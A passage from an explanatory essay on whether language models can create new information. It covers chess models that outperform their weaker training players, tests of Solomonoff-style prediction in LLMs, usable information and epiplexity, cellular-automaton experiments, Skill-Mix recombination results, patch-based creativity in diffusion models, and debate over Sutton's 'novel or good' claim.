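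At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players in their training data. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move. Different players make different terrible moves, so none of these moves becomes the model's most probable choice.

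Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, a model needs a low temperature to do better than the best person in its data. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned its data perfectly reproduces the average behaviour of the people in it, and an average cannot be better than the best of them. The proof assumes that every person contributes equally to every kind of question. If experts wrote mostly about what they knew best, a model might do better than any one of them even at a temperature of 1.

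A model can also outperform the people it learns from when they are good at different things. Suppose one player always finds the best opening move but picks at random among four moves in the endgame, and another does the opposite. If half the test positions come from each stage, each player is right 62.5 percent of the time. A model trained equally on both gives the best move a probability of 62.5 percent in every position and each of the other three 12.5 percent, so at a temperature near zero it always picks the best move.

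The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. The researchers attribute this to better players making more similar moves, which leaves fewer independent errors to cancel out. In common positions, the recorded moves did vary less when the data included stronger players. Random mistakes may roughly explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000, because 2000 players know things that no 1500 player knows.

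Zhang and colleagues stress that their results show that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. The opposite happens with a widespread misconception (right-hand column of the table). At a low temperature, a model trained on it will repeat the error more consistently than the people who hold it. All three chess models were the same size, so the gains came from the variety in the data and the way the software chose moves, and the results do not show what adding parameters would do.

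### Whether models look for short programs

The calculator example suggests that a model that found the shortest program that produces its data would have found the rule behind the data and could apply it to new cases. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor based on this idea. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and combines their predictions. After 2, 4, 6, 8 it strongly favours 10, because "count up in twos" is a very short program. No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, but some researchers think language models approximate it.

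Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, approximates Solomonoff's ideal method. They combine a language model with the code that arithmetic coding produces for a text, and treat the combination as a program that outputs the text. A lower loss means a shorter code, so the program gets a larger weight, and the total weight of all such programs moves closer to Solomonoff's total.

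Wan and Mei build the model's parameters into the machine that runs the programs, so the parameters add nothing to a program's length. This is the same choice as leaving out the right-hand column in the table of compression results, where including the parameters made Llama 2's output 158 times larger. Zenil and colleagues object that Wan and Mei's programs are only some of those in Solomonoff's mixture, and that giving those programs more weight does not show that the others stop mattering.

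In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) gives a different argument for the same side. Developers usually push parameters towards zero during training, a practice called weight decay. Musat proves that, for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, the smallest total magnitude of the parameters needed to compute a function depends almost entirely on the length of the shortest program for that function. Weight decay therefore favours short programs. However, the result applies only to the best possible set of parameters, which training may never find.

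*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reviews some evidence that neural networks favour simple functions, but leaves open whether this preference extends to all short programs. A sceptical paper, *Solomonoff induction* (2026), points out that any predictor favours some things over others and so prefers "simplicity" of some kind. Evidence that networks prefer simplicity therefore does not show that their preference is the same as Solomonoff's.

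Zenil and colleagues tested the claim directly on 26 versions of openly available language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's full mixture, so they used a small one made of 177,591 programs that output sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some programs repeat a digit or a short pattern, and others calculate each digit from the one or two before it. The shortest program takes 3.58 bits to describe and the longest takes 20.43, so the shortest gets about 117,000 times as much weight as the longest.

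The test relies on a guarantee that holds for every such mixture. If a mixture gives 10 percent of its weight to a simple predictor, it gives any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the predictor does, so its code for the sequence is at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits longer. The researchers used a standard code that does not take program length into account as the simple predictor, and measured how many more bits each language model needed on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model needed 4.5 more bits, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Writing down 24 such digits without any prediction takes only 38 bits.

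Zenil and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict text does not by itself produce Solomonoff's kind of predictor. The evidence supports that, but the limit of 3.32 bits depends on the choice to give the simple code a 10 percent share of the mixture. With a 1 percent share, the limit would be 6.64 bits, and the best model would pass at 24 digits. On sequences of 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit stayed 7 to 13 bits behind, as they would if they were mixtures that gave the simple code a smaller share, while three others kept falling further behind.

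Size had no clear effect. Larger models behaved more like the mixture of programs in one family and less like it in another. Much of the first trend disappeared when the researchers put spaces between the digits. The test used only the models' immediate predictions of the next digit, without letting them work anything out in writing first. Zenil and colleagues regard the newer frontier systems Fable and Astra as more than purely statistical language models, and so as better, though still limited, candidates for this kind of prediction.

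In a separate experiment, better compression did not always mean finding the rule. Several methods were given the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. A statistical compressor needed far fewer bits than a small neural network to encode those 64 bits, yet both predicted only about 54 percent of them correctly. A method that averaged the predictions of all candidate programs consistent with the first 16 bits reached 75 percent. It weighted the programs equally and did better than a version that favoured short ones. Having the right program among the candidates mattered more here than favouring short programs.

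Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, ran a harder test on models with up to 675 billion parameters and some frontier systems. They listed all 86 million valid programs up to a certain length for a very simple computer. In one task, they showed the models examples of what a hidden program did and asked for its output on a new input. In another, the models had to continue a program's output. The best models answered up to 92 percent of the questions correctly, but 45 of the 46 sets of predicted probabilities that the researchers could examine were further from those of the program mixture than the probabilities from random typing were.

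Larger models gave more correct answers but came no closer to the mixture's probabilities. The prompts did not describe the simple computer, so there was no reason to expect the models to favor the programs that are short on it. A model can evidently work out what many hidden programs do without weighting them as Solomonoff proposed, and that ability still helps a person who needs the right output for a new input.

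## Deduction, computation and observers with limited time

Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a few seconds and gives 8,051. Finding the two factors from 8,051 takes longer, even though 8,051 fully determines them. A computer can multiply much larger primes in a fraction of a second, but finding the factors from the product takes longer than anyone can wait. Shannon's theory treats the two directions alike, and so does algorithmic information theory, which uses the lengths of programs instead of probabilities. Both theories count everything that follows from the data, whether or not anyone has time to work it out. People and models have limited time, so they can learn something new from a calculation.

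### The length of the shortest program

Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to shorter programs. The algorithmic information in an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The first million binary digits of π contain very little algorithmic information, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. K(x) is defined for a single object, without probabilities, so the rules of chess have some algorithmic information even though they have no entropy.

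Processing an object cannot add much to it. For any computation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a small constant. To prove this, join the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, with c bits of instructions for passing the output of one to the other. The combined program outputs f(x), so the shortest program that does so cannot be longer.

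Let x be the axioms of a mathematical theory, and let f be a program that tries every proof of up to a million symbols and prints every theorem it reaches. Because f is short, all those theorems together contain only slightly more algorithmic information than the axioms. A single theorem can contain more than the whole list, because a program that prints only that theorem has to specify which one. For example, if N is a random number with a million digits, the theorem "N = N" contains more than 3 million bits of algorithmic information but is uninteresting, so high algorithmic information is not a sign of a discovery.

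In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin proved a counterpart of the data processing inequality that applies to individual objects. It concerns the algorithmic information that one object has about another, which is the number of bits by which having the first shortens the shortest program for the second. No computation can increase this information by much more than the length of the program that carries it out. Random choices can increase it only by luck, and the chance of gaining m bits falls roughly as 2⁻ᵐ. For example, a program that guesses a 20-bit password at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

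### How a deduction can inform anyone

Philosophers found the same problem in logic. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out, yet people learn from proofs. Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

Hintikka's solution was that some apparent possibilities are contradictions that nobody has noticed yet. For example, a village whose barber shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves sounds possible, but the barber would have to shave himself if and only if he did not. This contradiction is easy to find. Others appear only when the reasoner considers many individuals and the relations among them, and no program can detect them all. Hintikka's "depth information" counts only genuine possibilities, so deduction leaves it unchanged. His "surface information" also counts contradictions that have not yet been found,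 so it increases when deduction exposes some of them.

In 2009 the philosophers Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi replied that Hintikka's account solves only part of the problem. On that account, reasoning that uses only "and", "or", "not" and "if" never increases surface information, because it brings in no new individuals. But such reasoning can be extremely hard, and no known method is fast in every case.

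D'Agostino and Floridi traced the difficulty of deduction to temporary assumptions. For example, the premises might be that Ana or Ben left last and that each always locks the door. To conclude that the door is locked, a reasoner assumes first that Ana left last and then that Ben did, although the premises establish neither. They called these assumptions "virtual information". Conclusions that need none are easy to reach, and the work grows as the reasoner has to make assumptions within assumptions.

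These accounts explain how a conclusion can be new to someone who accepts the premises, but they do not give a number that anyone could calculate for a language model's training data.

### A number and its factors

Suppose a program picks two random primes, each 1,024 binary digits long, and publishes only their product. There are about 2¹⁰¹³·⁵ such primes, so the pair has an entropy of about 2,026 bits. The product determines the pair, so the mutual information between the product and the pair is also about 2,026 bits, the maximum possible. The factors also add almost no algorithmic information to the product, because a few lines of code can find them by trying every possible divisor.

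That code would take longer to finish than anyone could wait, and much of the internet's encryption relies on this. Under both classical theories, a person who reads the product has complete information about the factors, yet cannot work out what they are. If someone then reveals the factors, that person learns something new and can confirm it with a single multiplication.

The order in which a reader meets the numbers also matters. If a text gives the two primes and then their product, a model that can multiply will predict the product exactly. If the product comes first, the primes will look at least partly random. In Shannon's theory the total is the same either way:

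H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

Finzi and colleagues prove that this equality fails for readers limited to polynomial time, whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof assumes that some ways of shuffling strings are easy to carry out but hard to reverse, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

### Information that a given reader can use

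Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a particular reader. They start from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all programs that finish within a second. The usable information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty a predictor in V can achieve when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest a predictor in V can achieve when given X. The penalty is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual value of Y, as in language model training. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

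Processing can increase usable information. For example, someone tosses two fair coins, and Y is whether they match. The reader can look at only one coin, and the chance of a match is still 1/2 after seeing either one. The coins therefore provide the reader with no usable information about Y, although their mutual information with Y is 1 bit. If a helper who sees both coins writes "same" or "different" on a card, the card gives the reader 1 bit of usable information, even though the helper used only the coins.

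The paper's main example is a message encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone with the public key and unlimited time could recover the message, so the encrypted version has as much mutual information with the message's topic as the plain version does. But for a program that classifies ordinary text, the encrypted version has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it adds some. Xu and colleagues explain the success of neural networks similarly. A network's features cannot have more mutual information with what a photograph shows than the photograph's pixels do, but they make it easier to predict what the photograph shows.

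Shannon's limit still applies in most cases. If the reader already knows how common each answer is, H_V(Y) equals the ordinary entropy of Y. No predictor can reduce uncertainty about Y below the ordinary entropy that remains after seeing X, so in that case usable information cannot exceed mutual information. In the coin example, usable information rises from 0 to its maximum of 1 bit.

This measure also handles some mathematical questions that Shannon's cannot. If someone picks a large number at random and asks whether it is prime, the number determines the answer, but how much of that information is usable depends on the reader. For a single fixed theorem, the usable information is still zero, because a predictor that always answers "true" is correct without any data.

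Finzi and colleagues raise two objections. First, the set V limits the time needed to use a predictor but not the time needed to find it, so it may include predictors that no feasible training would produce. Second, the measure describes how well a reader can predict something, not how much the reader had to learn to do so.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Their own measure puts a single limit, T, on the whole process. It considers every program that can assign probabilities to possible datasets within time T. For each program P, it adds the program's length to the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with those probabilities:

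|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The program with the smallest total divides the information in the data into two parts. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures the structure that a reader with this much time can find. The number of bits still needed to encode the data is the data's time-bounded entropy, and measures what looks random to that reader.

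Suppose there are four candidate programs for a dataset of a million bits:

| What the program does | Length in bits | Bits to encode the data | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as random | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1 second |
| Uses some common patterns | 5,000 | 600,000 | 605,000 | 1 minute |
| Stores many passages word for word | 300,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 | 1 minute |
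| Reruns the process that produced the data | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 years |

With a limit of one hour, the program that uses common patterns has the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000. With no limit, rerunning the process gives the smallest total and the epiplexity falls to 2,000 bits, so a reader with less time may need to learn more.

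Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can increase time-bounded entropy. Their example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Stretching a seed of k bits into an output of n bits raises time-bounded entropy by at least n − k bits, apart from a small correction. Stretching 256 bits to a million therefore adds nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy, although the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits.

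To see why, suppose that a fast program could usually encode the generator's output in 20 fewer bits than its length. No program can do this for more than about one in 2²⁰ of all possible strings, because there are too few short codes. Checking whether the program saves 20 bits would therefore quickly distinguish the generator's output from random strings, but by definition no such test exists. The same reasoning applies to any other saving.

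This theorem proves that a deterministic calculation can create information for a bounded observer, but the information is noise. A companion theorem shows that the output has almost no epiplexity. Neither theorem shows that a model can produce anything worth learning, and both rely on the unproven assumption that pseudorandom generators exist.

### Measuring what a model has learned

Nobody can search through every program, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest method uses the loss recorded during training. Suppose a model trains on four million tokens, with an average loss of 8 bits per token on the first million, 6 on the second and 5 on the rest. Encoding the tokens while the model learns takes 8 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 24 million bits. If the finished model's average loss on the same tokens is 5 bits, encoding them all with it would take 20 million bits.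 The difference, 4 million bits, is the estimate of how much information the model has learned.

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Random data leaves the curve flat, and a simple repeating pattern makes it drop almost at once, so both give a small area. Data with a lot of learnable structure makes the curve fall gradually over a long period, which gives a large area.

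The method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one compressed size from another and better compression could reduce either. The difference is therefore not an upper or lower bound. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter method in *Requential Coding*. A "student" model generates possible training examples, and a "teacher" model trained on real data selects which ones the student learns from. Anyone who has the untrained student, the training procedure and the random seed can rebuild the trained student from a list of the teacher's selections. The list is short when the two models make similar predictions, so its length measures what the teacher adds, however many parameters the student has.

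Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve method usually gives a figure several times larger than the stricter method does, though the two tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest experiments use elementary cellular automata. Each has a row of cells that are either on or off, and a rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues applied three of the 256 possible rules to rows of 64 cells for 48 steps, then trained language models to predict the final row directly from the first.

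| Rule | A cell's next state | Result of training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's state | Loss quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | No progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if at least one neighbour is on | Loss kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

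Rule 15 is easy because the 48 reversals cancel out, so the final row is the first row moved 48 cells to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing. Under rule 54, patterns called gliders travel along the row and collide, so a model can improve its predictions by learning how they behave. All three rules are equally short, and in each case the first row fully determines the final row, so the differences in what a model could learn came from the calculation that produced the data.

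Another experiment with rule 54 shows that a model may learn this structure to avoid a longer calculation. Some models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out the row after every four steps. With limited computation, direct prediction worked better, and epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. The researchers think the step-by-step models had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. They explain the size of AlphaZero's network in the same way. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every line of play, but no computer could run it to the end.

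### Working backwards from incomplete data

A model may also need to learn a method that the program generating its data never uses. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a detective story, whose author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. To predict the murderer's name before the story reveals it, a model has to infer it from the clues, which the author never had to do.

To test this, they applied rule 30 to rows of 32 cells for four steps and deleted up to five cells from the starting row before giving it to a model. The generating program only has to apply the rule and delete the cells. A model that predicts the final row well has to infer what the missing cells could have been. With five cells missing, there are 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, and each cell of the final row that the model receives can rule some of them out.

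The models' loss fell to the theoretical minimum of one bit per missing cell. The computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with the number of missing cells, as it would if the models had learned to try every possibility. Epiplexity also increased with the number of missing cells.

A second version was easier. The program generated random sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The model received the sequence and part of the table. To predict well, it had to use the probabilities it was given and estimate the others by counting how often each symbol followed another, which the generating program does not do. Models reached the loss expected from combining the two methods, and epiplexity was higher when they received part of the table than when they received all or none of it.

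The researchers inferred these methods from the loss and did not identify them inside the networks, but no model could have reached the minimum loss without doing something equivalent. The experiments therefore refute the common claim that a model trained to imitate a process can learn only what the process does. The results are consistent with the data processing inequality, because a reader with unlimited time could have derived the same methods from the generating program.

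### Chess games written in reverse

In the chess experiment, Finzi and colleagues took games from Lichess and wrote each one in two orders, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same facts. A model that sees the moves first can work out the position by following them, but a model that sees the position first has to predict moves that lead to it.

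The models had between 1 million and 160 million parameters. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but also gave higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared when the researchers used little computation, probably because the models then learned only superficial patterns that both versions share.

The researchers next gave a 10-million-parameter model from each group 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did equally well on difficult chess puzzles. When they had to judge which side was ahead and by how much, the model trained with the position first was clearly more accurate. It had learned something more useful for this task despite its higher loss. The comparison covers one pair of orderings in one game, so it does not show that harder orderings generally help.

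### What more computation can extract from text

The same methods can compare ordinary datasets. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens each of random strings, repeating strings, images and text. Both kinds of string contained little learnable structure, images contained much more, and text contained the most. Finzi and colleagues found that over 99 percent of the information in a collection of small images was random, and that most of this random information was unpredictable detail in individual pixels.

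For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues combined the loss-curve method with scaling laws from earlier research. If computation is unlimited, a dataset of D tokens has an estimated epiplexity of

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls as training data increases. With their values for text (β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion), a trillion tokens come to about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. That is about 3 percent of all the information in the text, and the rest looks random. The same number of tokens from raw images of 32 by 32 pixels comes to about 5 billion bits.

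Far below this limit, the formula implies that ten times as much computation extracts only about 1.5 times as much structure. So a larger model given more computation can learn more from the same data, but with diminishing returns and only up to a limit that depends on the amount of data. These figures are extrapolated using the cruder of the two methods, which tends to overestimate.

A model's number of parameters is a poor guide to how much it has learned. Qiu and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained to the same loss and found that the larger ones took fewer bits to describe. When the researchers increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, the description grew, but more slowly than the model.

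### How much weight epiplexity can bear

The theory guarantees far less structure than these estimates suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove only that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a trillion bits, that logarithm is about 40. The proof doesn't identify any such dataset, and it relies on unproven assumptions from cryptography. The estimate of 90 billion bits for text depends on how neural networks learn, and there might be a much shorter program that predicts the text equally well.

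The network and training settings also affect the result. Even the stricter method has a known flaw. Its figure can only increase during training, although a model may forget some of what it learned earlier.

High epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learned will be useful. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) describe the connection between epiplexity and usefulness as "largely untested" before their work in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained five 124-million-parameter models, each on a different kind of text, such as scientific papers, program code or Wikipedia articles. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity tended to do better on seven tests of general ability, with a correlation of 0.88. But with only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

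Su and colleagues then used estimated epiplexity to decide which kinds of text to use more of in training. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the average test score slightly, from 42.2 to 43.3 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the best earlier method.

Epiplexity also does not depend on whether the data is true. A consistent encyclopedia of an invented world could have as much epiplexity as an encyclopedia of the real one.

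### Information in the choice of calculation

Lydia Nottingham, in the newsletter lydianottingham, defends the classical inequality against measures such as usable information. Nottingham accepts the examples as "basically factual" but argues that they leave out the information needed to choose the right calculation. Nottingham has no training in the field and calls the conclusion highly uncertain.

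The argument works well against one example in the post, from the researchers Pimentel and Cotterell. They take observations from a source with an unknown average, subtract the true average from each, and show that the results are more useful to a reader than the original observations. But subtracting the true average requires knowing it, so whoever does this adds information. Nottingham makes the same point about language models. The features that a trained network computes from a sentence reflect all its training text, and an equation that includes only the sentence leaves that text out.

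Encryption is a harder case for this argument. According to Nottingham, a reader who tries every possible decryption needs to know the language of the message to recognise the right one. That is true of many ciphers, but Xu and colleagues assume that the reader has the public key. In basic RSA, such a reader can encrypt each candidate message and compare the result with the intercepted one, without knowing any language. The reader still needs a procedure, as Nottingham also points out. A few lines of code are enough, but the reader doesn't have time to run them.

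The bound on algorithmic information includes a term, K(f), for the length of the shortest program that carries out the procedure f. When f is a trained network, K(f) may be billions of bits, and much of the information the output seems to add may come from the network itself. A short program that searches for factors has a tiny K(f), and nearly all of its benefit comes from running it. Nottingham's argument accounts for the information contained in the procedure but not for the benefit of running it.

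So the two sides are mostly measuring different things. Xu and colleagues overstate their case when they describe computation as "invalidating the famous data processing inequality", because that theorem concerns mutual information and remains true. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses their measure to test datasets, says more accurately that processing can make existing information more usable without creating any in Shannon's sense.

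Nottingham's objection applies in full when a language model gives the population of a town, because the model took that information from its training data. But a model asked to factor a number may return the result of a long calculation, which the training data never contained.

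## Whether recombining known parts yields anything new

A language model can also produce something new with very little calculation by recombination, which means putting together parts that many of its training texts contain in an arrangement that none of them contains. Shannon's phrase about the English writer was a simple case, because every pair of neighbouring words came from a book. There is good evidence that models recombine, but people disagree about whether the results can be both new and good when nothing in the system tests them.

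### Why most combinations are new

Suppose someone picks 5 writing skills from a list of 1,000, and then one of 100 topics. The number of possible assignments is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) × 100 ≈ 8.25 × 10¹⁴

A training set of 15 trillion tokens divides into about 250 billion passages of 60 tokens, or roughly three sentences each. Even if every passage used five of the skills on one of the topics, and no two passages shared a combination, the training set would cover only about one combination in 3,300. So a model that does well on randomly chosen combinations cannot be relying on having seen them.

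A new combination of known parts isn't worth much for its novelty alone, and making a given combination work is difficult. For example, choosing 5 ingredients from 1,000 gives more than 8 trillion combinations, and nearly all of them are missing from cookbooks, often because they would taste awful.

### Combining skills on demand

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea. The researchers collected 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. They drew k skills and one topic at random, gave the model definitions and examples of the skills, and asked for a text on the topic that used all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences.

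One prompt asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to write about duelling using a metaphor, some everyday physics, a statistical syllogism and a self-serving bias. GPT-4's duellist called the fight a "dance with steel" and victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". The duellist also claimed to be nimble, like most duellists of similar reputation, and blamed any possible defeat on uneven ground. The answer was four sentences long instead of three, but GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check its work. The researchers took the test themselves and needed more than seven minutes per question.

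GPT-4 also graded the texts. To get full marks, a text had to show every skill, stay on topic, be the right length and make sense. Only the best of three attempts counted. The table gives the percentage of prompts with full marks; a dash means the researchers did not run the test.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
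| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

The stricter version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name.

The three Llama 2 models share the same training data, so comparing them shows the effect of size. The larger models combined two skills successfully more often, so extra parameters alone can let a model do more with the same text. But size is far from the only factor. Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from another family, got full marks on 27 percent of the two-skill prompts, while a 70-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 2 did so on 42 percent.

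GPT-4's scores fall as it has to combine more skills, but much of the fall is what one would expect from small failures adding up. When asked to combine six skills, it illustrated about 84 percent of them on average. If it succeeded at each skill independently 84 percent of the time, it would illustrate all six 35 percent of the time, not far above the 29 percent the researchers measured. These scores are from 2023, and later models are far more capable, so the figures for five and six skills do not mark a limit.

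A list of 101 skills is too short for counting alone to prove that GPT-4's combinations were new. It allows about 8 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, and a large training set has more sentences than that. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often the combinations occur. In a public collection of web text, each of the less common skills appeared in at most 1.44 percent of sentences on average, each topic in at most 0.22 percent, and there were at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the average number of times a given five-skill combination appears with a given topic is at most

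0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

At most about 7 percent of the combinations appear in the collection. GPT-4 got full marks on 12 percent in the stricter version, so even if it succeeded on every combination in the collection, at least two fifths of its successes were on new ones. With six skills, the expected number of appearances per combination drops to 0.001, while GPT-4 succeeded on 8 percent, so nearly all its successes must have been on new combinations.

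The calculation has two weak points. GPT-4's training data is secret, and skills may not occur independently, since a rhetoric textbook may use many on one page. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills. The five-skill result could fail for either reason, but the six-skill result has a margin of about 80 to 1.

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, two of the researchers behind Skill-Mix, had already proposed a theory of why models should be able to do this. It treats each piece of text as using a random handful of skills from a long list. Nearly every new piece of text then needs a combination absent from the training data, so a model can predict new text well only if it can handle such combinations. Under the theory's assumptions, a model with lower loss is better at combining skills, and a tenfold increase in scale roughly doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

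The Llama 2 results agree only loosely with the theory. Scores collapsed at two skills for the 7-billion-parameter model and at three for the 70-billion-parameter model, but these models differ only in size, and the theory concerns scaling more broadly. Writers also don't choose their skills at random, as the theory assumes. The theory explains how learning from examples could teach a model to combine skills in general, but it does not show that the combinations are worth making.

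### Images assembled from patches

In small image models, researchers can see exactly where the new arrangements come from. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Developers train the model by adding noise to real pictures and having the network learn to remove it.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) start from the fact that a network that had learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At each step, it would calculate how likely the noisy picture was to have come from each training picture, and move it towards them in proportion to those probabilities. As the noisy picture approached one training picture, that one would become more probable as the origin and be given more weight, until the result was an exact copy. Anything original must therefore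 come from the network's failure to fully meet its training objective.

The networks are convolutional, and they fail in two systematic ways. Each pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood around it, and the network treats a patch in much the same way wherever it lies in the picture. Different parts of the picture can therefore move towards different training pictures, producing a mosaic of patches from many of them.

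The smallest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. If each pixel responds to the 3 by 3 block of pixels around it, the theory allows every black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its block. A 32 by 32 picture made of 16 two-row bands, each either black or white, meets this rule because every pixel matches at least six of the nine pixels in its block, counting itself. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such pictures, and only two of them were in the training set.

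Kamb and Ganguli turned the theory into formulas and gave the formulas and trained networks the same random noise, using four collections of small pictures, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces. With the version of the theory that best suited each network, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formulas also predicted the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. Late in the process, each pixel responds to an area less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

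Larger image models add self-attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. For a network of this kind, the match between the patch theory's predictions and the network's output fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 reached by a theory of pure copying. The network often seemed to turn the mosaic that the theory predicted into a coherent object. The patch theory therefore explains simple networks well and larger ones partly, but it does not cover language models.

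It also shows that a more powerful model is not necessarily more original. Given only the black picture and the white one, a sufficiently flexible network would return only those two. The simpler network produces the striped pictures because it cannot take in the whole image at once, and the same limitation causes the three-legged trousers.

### Novel or good, but never both

In June 2026 Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that this sort of novelty can never amount to discovery. *AI Creativity and Discovery*, his recorded talk to a meeting about AI in science and mathematics, starts from an old joke about a researcher whose work is both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks the joke describes every model trained only on examples.

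Sutton reasons that such a model makes a long series of choices, each of which could go several ways. A choice that follows the training data is good, because people or nature produced the data, while a random choice is novel. The output is therefore "either novel or good", but "never both at the same time". This does no harm in summaries and factual answers, since a novel fact in a summary is usually a mistake, but he considers it devastating for science.

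The conclusion does not follow from the description of the choices, because one output can contain both kinds. Suppose a model has learned the rule for addition and writes a sum by picking two numbers at random and then working out the answer:

48,213,907 + 6,550,318 = 54,764,225

Because the digits are random, the sum is very unlikely to have appeared before, and the learned rule makes it correct even though nothing checked it. Similarly, the researchers' random draw supplied the unusual combination in the duelling passage, and what GPT-4 had learned made the sentences fit together.

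Sutton could answer that a new sum is not a discovery, and that the rule behind it still came from the data. That is reasonable, but it narrows his claim to saying that any part of the output the learned patterns don't determine can be good only by luck. If luck means blind chance, even this is too strong, as Sutton seems to accept later in the talk. He says that a good scientist does not choose theories to test at random, and that in practice variation is "always partly informed and partly blind". A model whose guesses are partly informed can be right much more often than one that guesses blindly.

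François Fleuret, a machine learning researcher, has replied differently, arguing that the distribution a model learns comes from people who had new ideas. A model that predicted a physicist's writing perfectly would have to give a reasonable probability to the physicist's next idea, even if nobody had published it. Real models are not that good, but suppose that encoding the central idea of a future paper would take 40 bits with one model and 20 bits with a better one. The first would produce the idea about once in a trillion attempts, and the second about once in a million. A larger model that predicts better can therefore be a much better source of ideas, even if it only imitates.

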